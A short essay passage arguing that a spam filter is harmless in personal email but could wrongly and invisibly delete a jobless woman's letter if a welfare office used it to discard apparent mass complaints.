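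Hardly anyone needs a reason for a spam filter's decisions. Users can switch it off or recover a message from the junk folder, and having another person read all their mail first would be worse. But the consequences depend on where the filter is used. If a welfare office used one to delete messages that looked like mass complaints, it might delete the only letter in which a woman explained that she had been out of work since December. She wouldn't know it had been deleted, and the office would treat her as someone who hadn't replied.
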